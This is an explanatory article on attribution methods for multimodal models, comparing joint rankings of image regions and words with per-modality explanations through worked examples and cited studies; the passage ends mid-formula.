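# Joint and per-modality attribution: ranking image regions and text tokens together in explanations of multimodal models

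## What does it mean to rank image regions and words in one list?

Attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For an image classifier, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, and for a text classifier, as words highlighted in stronger or weaker colour. A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as a photograph and a question about it. Its predictions can be explained with a heatmap for the image and separate highlighting for the words, or with a joint ranking, which orders image regions and words in a single list.

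*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from VQA v2, a public collection of questions about images. The picture shows someone brushing their teeth, the question is about bad breath, and the correct answer is "yes". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation scores only three parts of this input: the mouth, the hair and the word "breath".

| Separate explanations | One joint ranking |
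|---|---|
| Heatmap: mouth 1.00, hair 0.08 | 1. mouth, 38 |
| Highlighted text: "breath" 1.00 | 2. "breath", 25 |
| | 3. hair, 3 |

In the left column, the mouth and the word both appear at full strength because each display is scaled to its own maximum. The right column puts all three on one scale, where the mouth ranks above the word.

A score in either column depends on several choices. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into contributions from its input features. They distinguish it from interpretability, which is a property of the whole model, and from causal analysis. Most attribution scores are relative to a chosen reference input, and reading them causally takes assumptions that studies rarely state.

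A unit is the smallest part of the input that receives a score. In an image it may be a square patch, a detected object or a superpixel (a connected patch of similar pixels), and in a text it may be a word or a token, which is the word or word fragment that a language model processes. Many methods remove a unit to find out what it contributes. Most models cannot accept an input with a part missing, so these methods put something else in its place, called a replacement. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blurs the image regions it removes and replaces the words with a meaningless padding token.

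Attribution also needs a target output, one number whose rise or fall the scores account for. It can be the score of a class or a listed answer, or the similarity between an image and a text. The choice affects even the sign of the scores. In the bad-breath case one of the two models that Qin and colleagues examined answered "no". They explained its score for "yes" all the same, and most units came out negative, as evidence against that answer. For a model that writes its answer word by word, the target can be the likelihood of the whole response. Yuan and colleagues hold a generated response $y_1,\dots,y_n$ fixed and, when they alter the input $X$, compute

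$$f(X)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\right),$$

the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the response's tokens. They use this number to test a ranking, by removing or restoring units in ranked order and measuring how fast it falls or recovers (deletion and insertion tests).

### Three kinds of model

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, and the output is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. Training raises this similarity for matching image-text pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. The encoders process image and text independently, as *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) notes, so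 no region interacts with any word until the final comparison. CLIP does not answer questions directly, so Qin and colleagues join the question to a candidate answer and use the similarity between that text and the photograph as the target output.

*LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) mixes the two inputs much earlier. It uses an object detector to pick 36 objects from each image, and represents each by a vector of visual features and its box coordinates. The sentence enters as a sequence of word pieces. Nine layers process the words, and five separate layers process the objects. Five cross-modality layers then use cross-attention, in which every word can draw information from the objects and every object from the words. For question answering, Tan and Bansal pre-trained the model to choose from a table of 9,500 candidate answers, so the natural target output is the score of one answer in such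 a table.

Most recent vision-language models put image and text tokens in one sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder that turns the image into a grid of features and a small network that merges each 2 × 2 block into one visual token, with the same width as the language model's word vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the preceding version, Qwen2.5-VL, visual tokens enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Qwen3-VL keeps that version's three-part layout and also adds features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3.5 also inserts visual tokens into the stream of language tokens. The order of the tokens matters. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out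 that in Gemma 3, another model of this kind, image tokens can draw on one another but not on a question that follows the image. The question's tokens can still draw on the image.

Image patches and words in a single token sequence can be ranked in one list, but different attribution methods can produce different rankings. Yuan and colleagues, who work mainly with Qwen3-VL, compare the ten highest-scoring tokens under three methods for a case in which the model correctly counts two dogs. Two existing methods include no image patches, and many of their top tokens are option letters, punctuation and words from the question. The third method, VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues developed, includes seven image patches.

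### Masking and LIME

Masking a unit means swapping it for its replacement and running the model again. A row of zeros and ones records which units are still visible. In the toy version of the bad-breath case there are three units and therefore eight possible rows, and the model might produce these scores for "yes":

| Visible units | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| mouth | 20 |
| "breath" | 10 |
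| hair | 0 |
| mouth, "breath" | 60 |
| mouth, hair | 26 |
| "breath", hair | 10 |
| all three | 66 |

The simplest attribution for a unit is the drop in the score when only that unit is removed from the full input. The drop is 56 points for the mouth, 40 for "breath" and 6 for the hair. These add up to 102, although there are only 66 points to explain, because much of the score appears only when the mouth and the word are both visible, and this method counts that part twice.

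LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses many masked versions at once. It draws random masks, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i ,\qquad \text{minimising}\quad \sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is visible and 0 if not, $f(z)$ is the original model's output on the masked input, and the weight $\pi(z)$ shrinks as the masked input gets further from the original input. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of unit $i$. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of units with a non-zero coefficient so that a person can take in the result. The fitted line is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the original model near one input. LIME needs only the model's outputs, not access to its internals, but it needs so many outputs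 that in 2016 a single explanation of the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

Fitting the line to all eight rows of the table with equal weights gives $g=-9+38\,z_{\text{mouth}}+25\,z_{\text{breath}}+3\,z_{\text{hair}}$, and its coefficients give the ranking from the start of the section. The line only approximates the model. It predicts 57 for the full input, where the true score is 66, because it has no term for two units acting together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and another that comes from the choice of units. For example, hiding and showing superpixels cannot explain why a model would label sepia-toned photographs "retro".

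### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it a general tool for attribution under the name SHAP. Start with every unit masked, reveal the units one by one, and credit each with the change in score at the moment it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. For the toy case there are six:

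| Order of appearance | mouth | "breath" | hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouth, "breath", hair | 20 | 40 | 6 |
| mouth, hair, "breath" | 20 | 40 | 6 |
| "breath", mouth, hair | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| "breath", hair, mouth | 56 | 10 | 0 |
| hair, mouth, "breath" | 26 | 40 | 0 |
| hair, "breath", mouth | 56 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **38** | **25** | **3** |

If $v(S)$ is the model's score with only the units in the set $S$ visible, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ units, the same average is

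$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$. The three values add up to 66, the difference between the full input and the fully masked one. They equal the coefficients of the fitted line here because nothing in this example depends on all three units at once, but in general the two differ. Since the values add up, one can also total them by modality. *MM-SHAP* (2022) reports these totals as the modality share, the percentage due to the text and to the image.

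Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that describe a prediction as a sum of unit scores, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a unit's score does not fall if the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also showed that a LIME-style regression returns exactly the Shapley values if $\pi(z)$ has one particular form. The proof takes $v$ as given, but someone still has to choose what the model receives in place of the hidden units. Sarpong and Commey call this often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method. Thirty units have more than a billion subsets, so real implementations use a sample of them.

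### Gradients and attention weights

Masking uses only the model's inputs and outputs. With access to the model's internals, one can also compute a gradient, the rate at which the target output changes when an input number changes slightly. One backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel and for every component of every word's vector, and a method then pools these into one score per unit. This takes much less computation than hundreds of masked runs, but a gradient describes only very small changes. If the model's confidence in its answer is already very high, the region that raised it can have a gradient close to zero. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in Sarpong and Commey's survey, addresses this by averaging the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one and multiplying by the difference between the two inputs. Its scores add up to the difference between the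 outputs for those two inputs.

Attention weights are numbers that the model computes anyway. In Tan and Bansal's notation, an attention layer compares a query vector $x$, say for the word "breath", with a set of context vectors $y_j$, say for the objects in the picture. It turns the match scores $a_j$ into weights

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(a_j)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)},$$

and its output is the sum of the context vectors in these proportions. A weight of 0.3 on the mouth means that the mouth's vector has a coefficient of 0.3 in that mixture, in one part of one layer. It does not mean that the answer owes 30% of its score to the mouth, since the vector may be short, or later layers may ignore what it carries. Qin and colleagues cite earlier doubts on this point: a high attention weight need not indicate causal importance.

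### Written justifications are a different subject

The phrase "multimodal explanation" often refers to something other than a joint ranking of image regions and words. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built a model that answers a question about an image, writes a sentence to justify the answer, and produces a map of the visual evidence. Asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about a picture of a hot dog, it answers "no", mentions the hot dog and its toppings in the sentence, and marks the hot dog in the image. The explanation is multimodal because it includes both a sentence and a map. The model learned to write the sentence from justifications that people had supplied, and it does not score the words of the question. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), uses the term more broadly, covering any method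 where the model or the explanation involves several modalities, even a text that explains a pure image classifier.

A written justification is easier to read than a list of scored patches and tokens, but it can leave out what influenced the model. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), cited by Yuan and colleagues, planted visual and textual biases in the inputs of vision-language models and examined the models' written reasoning. The models were less likely to acknowledge subtle visual cues than explicit textual ones.

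## Why are the image and the text usually explained separately?

Most attribution tools come from research on models with a single kind of input, and people who work on multimodal models have often reused them unchanged. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) calls for an end to this reuse and describes the usual practice as running an image method and a text method, then showing the two results side by side.

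Grad-CAM is a clear example of a tool that fits only one input type. It works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of feature maps, grids that record where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer and gives each a weight $\alpha_k^c$, the average gradient of the score for class $c$ over that map. It then computes

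$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Stretched over the photograph, the result is a coarse heatmap. In a model that also reads a question, the words can change the heatmap, because they affect the gradients. But the words have no place in the grid and receive no scores.

LIME and SHAP can in principle handle any mixture of inputs, because they only need parts that can be hidden. In practice, people set them up for one input type at a time. *Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data* uses LIME to weight words in the reports and superpixels in the images, and leaves a joint model for later. *T-MoXAI* (Inha, Vali and colleagues, 2026) lists SHAP as a technique for tables only, which matches much of its use, but the mathematics doesn't require it. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction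 of Metastasis* (2026) applies SHAP to a model that takes clinical notes and series of measurements, which required adapting SHAP to treat every token position and every time step as a separate feature.

Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed studies published between January 2020 and January 2024 in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* and found that most used attention weights as explanations. Attempts to adapt methods that need only a model's outputs were few and often required a lot of computation.

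### Units, replacements and displays

Explaining both modalities together requires dividing each into units, which differ greatly in number and also in meaning. *MultiSHAP* (2025) cuts an image of $H\times W$ pixels into squares of side $s$, which gives $m=HW/s^2$ patches, and adds the $n$ tokens of the text. With 16-pixel squares, a 224 × 224 image has 196 patches, while the question may have eight words. A word usually means something by itself, but a square patch may contain part of a cheek and some wallpaper. LEMON, by Qin and colleagues, fits one surrogate to all modalities but still needs a separate rule for dividing each modality and a separate replacement for its hidden units.

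Hiding part of an image raises problems that deleting a word does not. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compares three ways of hiding an object in a photograph. Covering its exact outline leaves a silhouette, from which the model may still recognise it. Covering a rectangle around the object hides the silhouette but can also cover parts of neighbouring objects. The third method covers a rectangle but restores the neighbours inside it. In tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the object that the question was about ranked first in 67% of cases with the third method, 60% with the outline and 58% with the plain rectangle. Deleting a word leaves no silhouette, though it can break the grammar of the sentence. Anyone who ranks image regions and words together must therefore also argue that covering a dog and deleting the word "dog" are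 comparable interventions, which separate explanations do not require.

Image and text explanations are also displayed differently. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) colours image regions green for evidence in favour of an answer and red for evidence against it, and shows the words' weights as a histogram. A heatmap keeps every region in its place, while a single numbered list loses the layout of the picture and the order of the sentence. LEMON ranks the modalities against each other, then the units within each modality, and also presents the results as a heatmap and highlighted text. The difference in display is probably the weakest practical reason for separation, since one colour scale across both displays would keep the layout and still allow comparison.

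### Human annotations often cover only the image

Researchers often check an explanation against marks that people have made on the same input. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQA-HAT, an early large collection of such marks for questions about images, gathered from about 800 online workers. Each worker saw a blurred photograph, a question and its correct answer, and used the mouse to sharpen as few regions as possible while leaving the question answerable. A second group answered from the partly sharpened pictures and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% with the original photographs, so the marked regions held most of what people needed. The collection covers 58,475 question-image pairs from the training data and 1,374 from the validation data. The workers read the question but did not mark its words. VQA-HAT can therefore serve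 as a reference for a heatmap given a question, but it cannot be used to check which word mattered or whether a region mattered more than a word.

Das and colleagues compared these maps with the attention maps of two question-answering models. They reduced every map to a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the cells and correlated the rankings. They used ranks because the temperature setting can make a model's attention map more concentrated or more diffuse without changing the order of the cells. The best model map reached a correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, while the human maps reached 0.62 with one another. A predictor of where people look when they view a picture with no question in mind did better than the models, at 0.50. Much of that correlation came from a shared preference for the centre of the picture. After Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated positively with a centred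 map, the predictor's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model map's to 0.11.

Those models are long obsolete, but image-only references are still in use. In 2026, Qin and colleagues tested LEMON on a model that takes a chest X-ray, clinical text and vital signs. Their reference was a set of ellipses that radiologists had drawn on the X-rays, so they could measure agreement only for the image.

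### Explaining one modality while the other stays fixed

Lyu and colleagues describe the standard procedure. To explain the image, they run LIME on its regions and leave the question as it is. To explain the question, they run LIME on its words and leave the picture intact. (DIME first splits the model's output into a part that the modalities contribute separately and a part that depends on their combination, and applies the procedure to each.)

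The bad-breath example from the previous section shows what the procedure measures. Let $I$ be the set of image units, $T$ the set of text units and $v$ the model's score for "yes". The image run uses only the values $v(S\cup T)$ with $S\subseteq I$, meaning that "breath" is always visible. There are four such rows in the table of model scores: 10 with both image units hidden, 60 with the mouth visible, 10 with the hair visible and 66 with both. The text run uses only $v(I\cup S)$ with $S\subseteq T$, which leaves two rows: 26 without the word and 66 with it. Fitting a line to each set with equal weights gives these scores:

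| | mouth | hair | "breath" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image run, word visible | 53 | 3 | | 56 |
| Text run, image visible | | | 40 | 40 |
| Joint attribution | 38 | 3 | 25 | 66 |

Shapley values computed within each run are the same in this example. In general, they sum to $v(I\cup T)-v(T)$ in the image run, which is the amount the image adds once the text is there, and to $v(I\cup T)-v(I)$ in the text run, which is the amount the text adds once the image is there. Here the totals are 56 and 40, together more than the 66 points that the joint attribution divides, because both runs count the joint effect of the mouth and the word, just as removing one unit at a time did. Each set of scores is correct for its own run, but the two sets do not form a single ranking.

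*MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) presents a general tool for inspecting multimodal models in four stages, the first of which explains one modality at a time. The user chooses a trained model, an output and a "modality of interest". The tool then uses LIME, gradients or Shapley values to assign weights to the parts of that modality only.

The second stage measures links between modalities. The user picks a word, for example "birds", and the tool computes the gradient of the output with respect to that word's vector and sums the gradient's components. It then differentiates this sum with respect to every pixel or region. If the model only added an image part and a text part, $f(x_1,x_2)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$, the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ would be zero everywhere. Non-zero values therefore mark the regions whose effect depends on the word, and for "birds"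 they fall on the birds in the picture. The result is again a map of the image, but it differs for each word. The last two stages show which inputs activate the model's internal features and how those features combine into the prediction.

Liang and colleagues tested the stages by asking people to predict a model's output from its explanation. For LXMERT on questions about images, people who saw only the separate importance scores were right 55% of the time. Accuracy was 65% when the explanation also included the links between modalities, and 82% with all four stages. Each condition had only three participants, and those in the later conditions saw more information. The separate scores left out information that people could use, but no condition included a joint ranking, so the experiment cannot show whether one would have helped.

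PixelSHAP, the method from Goldshmidt's paper, holds the text fixed throughout. It extends TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores the tokens of a text prompt. One program detects the objects in a photograph and another traces their outlines. PixelSHAP then hides different sets of objects and sends each altered image to the vision-language model with the original prompt. Since the model writes free text and gives no class score, the target output is a similarity,

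$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(E(y),E(y_S)\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the answer to the original image, $y_S$ the answer when only the objects in $S$ are visible, and $E$ a separate model that turns a text into a vector. An object's Shapley value measures how much it helps to keep the answer close to the original one. PixelSHAP hides each object by itself first and then samples combinations. This took between about 15 and 74 seconds per image, depending on the model. Scoring objects and not pixels is what makes the computation feasible, because a photograph has thousands of pixels but usually only a few objects.

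To test the rankings, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write a question about each photograph in a set and name the object one must look at to answer it. With the most effective method of hiding objects, PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 50% to 67% of cases across four models. Always choosing the object nearest the centre was correct in 37%. These results measure agreement with GPT-4o's choice of object, so a model that answered from some other clue would lower PixelSHAP's score even if PixelSHAP had identified that clue correctly.

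### Grad-CAM for the image, SHAP for the rest

Medical AI systems often use a different algorithm to explain each modality. Rodis and colleagues describe a 2021 system for diagnosing skin lesions that uses Grad-CAM for the photograph and SHAP for the patient's age, gender and other tabular data. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review, finds the same division across the field, with mostly heatmaps for imaging and SHAP, often together with LIME, for structured data.

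Kiso, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal model integrating ultrasound and demographic data*, also explained the two kinds of input separately. They trained networks to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from an ultrasound image plus age, sex and body mass index. They made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the image, but for SHAP they cut the numerical branch out of the trained model and analysed it alone, on 50 cases. The average SHAP values were close to zero, and they concluded that the image drove the predictions. However, they had no SHAP score for the image to compare these values with, and an average near zero can also come from positive and negative values that cancel. Better evidence for their conclusion is that adding the three numbers significantly improved diagnosis in only one of eleven network designs.

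In *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis*, Dash, Bewoor and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for explaining each modality independently. They write that the way their model combines scans and clinical data aligns the two explanations. However, they still use Grad-CAM++ for the scans and SHAP for the clinical data, which produce a heatmap and a set of feature scores. Inha and colleagues, who predict fertility treatment outcomes and wheat yield, do compare modalities. They use Shapley values to pick out the important dates and attention weights to compare the image with the table at each date. Grad-CAM then scores image regions, and Integrated Gradients scores table entries. The attention weights are a different measure from the scores within each modality, so image regions and table entries still have no common scale.

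*Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* follows the same practice with actual text. Its model reads a chest X-ray and the radiologist's report. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to the X-ray, both with and without the report, and Integrated Gradients to the report's tokens with the X-ray removed. Removing the other modality can give a different result from holding it fixed. In the bad-breath example, the word "breath" adds 40 points when the picture is visible but only 10 when it is hidden. Readers who see two explanations side by side need to know whether each was computed with the other modality held fixed or removed.

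### The case for separate explanations

Asking which image regions mattered for a given question is reasonable. In VQA-HAT, people sharpened the floor of a photograph when they had to name the type of surface, and the area around the player and the racket when they had to name the game. A useful heatmap should also change with the question, and it can do so only if the question stays fixed while the regions vary. In many applications, the text hardly varies. Goldshmidt's main example is driving, where a model may report that a pedestrian is crossing the street and an engineer wants to know which of several pedestrians the report refers to. If the prompt is the same for every frame, ranking its words is of little use to the engineer.

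Ranking image regions only against each other also requires no common scale with the text. Applying any increasing function to the image scores, such as multiplying them all by ten, leaves the order of the regions unchanged. This is why Das and colleagues could compare human and machine maps even though mouse strokes and attention weights share no unit. Ranking a region against a word requires scores whose sizes mean the same thing in both modalities.

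Finally, explaining each modality separately leaves far fewer combinations to test. With $m$ image units and $n$ text units, there are $2^{m+n}$ ways to choose which units to hide, but only $2^m+2^n$ if one modality always stays intact. For ten regions and eight words, that is 262,144 against 1,280. Methods that only sample these combinations also benefit, because they have fewer scores to estimate from the same number of model runs. The separate approach skips every input in which part of the image and part of the text are hidden at once, and someone who only wants to know which region mattered for a given question does not need those inputs.

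## What is lost when each modality gets its own explanation?

Separate explanations do not need a common scale, and the usual way of displaying them removes any scale they had in common. Suppose that a model answers almost entirely from the question, and that an attribution method gives two image regions scores of 0.01 and 0.02 and two words scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing each pair by its own maximum produces this display:

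| Unit | Raw score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| region A | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| region B | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| word A | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| word B | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The image receives 2% of the total attribution, yet region B appears in the same full colour as word B, whose raw score is 45 times as high. Separate explanations preserve the order within each modality but lose the ratio between the highest image score and the highest word score, so image scores of 10 and 20 would have produced the same heatmap.

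*Multimodal VQA Interpret*, a tutorial for Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods, separately rescales pixel and word scores that were comparable to begin with. It runs Integrated Gradients once over the image and question together, so the pixel and word scores are parts of the same difference in the model's output. It then divides the word scores by their Euclidean norm (the square root of their summed squares) and passes the pixel scores to a plotting function that scales them on their own. That function finds the strongest pixels that together hold 2% of the map's total, divides all the pixel scores by the smallest value among them, and shows those strongest pixels in full colour. A warning that the picture may mislead appears only if this divisor is below 0.00001.

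The threshold does not depend on the text, so the weak image scores in the table would not trigger a warning. A strong image contribution can trigger one if it is spread over many pixels. The tutorial's pictures have 448 × 448 pixels, so a contribution of 1 spread evenly over them is about 0.000005 per pixel. The tutorial prints the unscaled totals for the text and the image, so readers can compare them, although positive and negative scores can cancel in those totals.

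Even before an image map is rescaled, the height of its peak can be a poor guide to whether the answer depended on the image. *AnswerMap* (2026), which presents a way of mapping the image regions behind a vision-language model's answer, tested which correct answers needed the image by deleting it entirely. Peak height, which reflected how concentrated the map was on one place, did not predict this. Its AUC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.49, and guessing gives 0.5.

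### When both inputs are needed, and when either is enough

Unscaled scores have a problem of their own, the double counting that appeared in the bad-breath example. It is easiest to see with only two players, the whole image $I$ and the whole text $T$. Let $v$ be the model's output with only the listed inputs present. Explaining each modality while the other stays fixed gives the image a credit of $v(IT)-v(T)$ and the text a credit of $v(IT)-v(I)$, which are the drops in output when that modality is removed. Here are three models, with the image's credit first in each pair:

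| Model | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Credits by removal | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Effects add | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

The question "What colour is the car on the left?" needs both the image and the text. Removing either one makes the question unanswerable, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits sum to twice the output. When an X-ray shows clear signs of pneumonia and the accompanying note records the diagnosis, either input suffices. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both credits are zero even though the output rose from 0 to 1. The separate credits are right if the effects of the two inputs add. The sum of the credits minus the total change in output is the interaction, $v(IT)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$,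 which is 1 if both inputs are needed and −1 if either suffices.

The problem also arises outside images and text. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are zero. They also consider a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. One of their rules for passing credit backwards through a network gives all the credit to the smaller input, although both matter.

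Separate scaling is worse when either modality alone suffices. Every region and every word then scores near zero because the other modality is intact. Dividing each modality's scores by their maximum stretches the small remaining fluctuations to full colour in both displays.

The Shapley values avoid the wrong totals. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, give the two-modality form, which without their normalising factor is

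$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\bigl[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(IT)-v(T)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value for the image averages what the image adds when it comes first and what it adds when the text is already there. The separate credits show whether removing the image would change the answer, but the Shapley values don't, because the image and the text get one half each whether the model needs both inputs or can answer with either one alone.

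Computing Shapley values also requires the output with neither input present, which the separate credits never use. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy over a whole dataset and replaced a single missing modality with zeros. When both were missing, they used the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, because a model's response to an all-zero input can depend on accidents of training such as its starting weights.

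Whether two effects add can depend on the scale used for the output. Suppose the log-odds of an answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are −2 with neither input, and the image and the text each add 4. The effects add exactly on this scale, so the separate credits of 4 and 4 are correct. The corresponding probabilities are about 12% with neither input, 88% with one and 99.8% with both. Removing one input when both are present lowers the probability by only 12 percentage points out of a total rise of 88, which looks like a case where either input alone is nearly enough. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use log-odds for their image-text attributions.

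### Agarwal's pneumonia example

Agarwal uses a medical example to argue that separate explanations mislead. A model reads a chest X-ray and a patient's notes and predicts pneumonia. A heatmap marks hazy areas in the lungs, and a separate text explanation marks the word "cough". Both look plausible because doctors associate them with pneumonia. The model may have combined them, or it may have used only the word, which often occurs with pneumonia labels in the training data. Agarwal argues that neither explanation shows which happened, and that a doctor might wrongly believe the model had checked the X-ray. In the illustrated version, the model uses the phrase "common cold" as a shortcut, and a joint explanation shows that it ignored the image.

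The example is hypothetical, and whether separate maps would hide the shortcut depends on the method used to make them. If the output does not depend on the X-ray at all, masking any part of it changes nothing, so every region scores zero and an unscaled heatmap would be blank. An unscaled heatmap made from gradients would also be blank. A heatmap can mislead if the output depends very slightly on the X-ray and the display magnifies that dependence. Attention weights can also mislead, because in a cross-attention layer like those of LXMERT, a word's weights over the objects in an image always sum to 1, even if the answer does not depend on the image.

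Agarwal also cites an experiment by Neo and colleagues (2024) on vision-language models, in which removing an object's tokens from the input hurt the models' ability to identify it more than removing the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. This is evidence against Integrated Gradients in those models, but it is weak evidence about separating modalities, since a joint ranking made with the same method could have the same weakness.

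There is much better evidence that medical models can answer without using the X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then changed the X-ray while keeping the question the same. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that receives the image, said "yes" to every question it answered. A text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, got 55.3% right, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), which both had the X-ray. On the questions where the finding was always present, the control got 91.8% right, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

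These figures are for the original X-rays. When the X-ray was replaced with another patient's, Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers if the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding, and 13.6% if it had the same label. Its answers depend on the image but do not follow the finding in question. An attribution method could correctly give the image a substantial score, which could easily hide this problem. LLaVA-Med-7B may still depend on the image, because its probability of "yes" could vary with the image without ever producing a "no". An attribution method that explains this probability might find some image influence.

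A joint explanation that gives nearly all the credit to one modality doesn't prove that the model is using a shortcut. A model that relies on a note may be working properly if the note reports a confirmed diagnosis. In an example from Hasić and colleagues, a classifier predicts pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) because of a tube in the X-ray, although the report rules the condition out. Their method assigns 86.8% of the attribution to the image. They point out that this figure narrows the search but doesn't show that relying on the image is inappropriate, since visual evidence can be decisive. To test whether the reliance is inappropriate, they remove the tube from the image, and the prediction changes.

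### Three requirements for a multimodal explanation

Agarwal proposes that explanations of multimodal models should satisfy three requirements: modality influence, synergistic faithfulness and unified stability. Let $f$ be the model, $E_m$ the explanation for modality $m$, and $x_{-m}$ the input with a neutral reference, such as a blank image, in place of that modality. Modality influence ties the change in the explanation to the change in the output:

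$$\Delta f_m=|f(x)-f(x_{-m})|,\qquad \Delta E_m=\lVert E_m(x)-E_m(x_{-m})\rVert,\qquad \Delta E_m\ \ge\ \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m ,$$

with constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\ge 0$. If the prediction collapses without the image, the image's explanation must change as well. Agarwal also wants the reverse, that the explanation should hardly change if removing the image has no effect. The inequality does not secure this. With $\Delta f_m=0$ it becomes $\Delta E_m\ge-\beta_m$, which is always true, so a bright heatmap on an ignored X-ray passes.

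An upper limit on $\Delta E_m$ would exclude that heatmap, but when either modality alone is enough to produce the output, a strict limit would also exclude Shapley values that divide the output correctly. In that case, removing the image leaves the output unchanged, while the image's Shapley value falls from one half to zero.

Synergistic faithfulness tests the parts that the explanation highlights. Let $x_m^{\text{keep}}$ be the input with only the highlighted parts of modality $m$, and $x_m^{\text{remove}}$ the input without them. The other modalities stay intact in both. The requirement is

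$$|f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{keep}})|\le\epsilon_m^{\text{keep}},\qquad |f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{remove}})|\ge\epsilon_m^{\text{remove}} .$$

Agarwal asks that the highlighted parts of every modality pass two tests. They must be enough to preserve the output, and removing them must change it substantially. The removal test would catch the pneumonia shortcut, because hiding the highlighted lung area doesn't change the prediction. But no explanation of this model can pass both tests in every modality. Even a correct explanation, which highlights "cough" and nothing in the X-ray, fails the removal test for the image. Explanations also fail that test when the X-ray and the note are each enough for the prediction, since hiding the evidence in one leaves the evidence in the other. Exempting any modality whose complete removal has no effect would solve the problem for a model that uses only the text, but when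 either modality is enough, both would be exempt and neither would be tested.

Unified stability limits how much an explanation may change when the input changes slightly. Within a modality, for two versions $x_m$ and $x_m'$ that are close together and have the same meaning,

$$\lVert E_m(\dots,x_m,\dots)-E_m(\dots,x_m',\dots)\rVert\le L'_m\lVert x_m-x_m'\rVert .$$

Across modalities, a tiny change $\eta_m$ in one must have little effect on the explanation of another:

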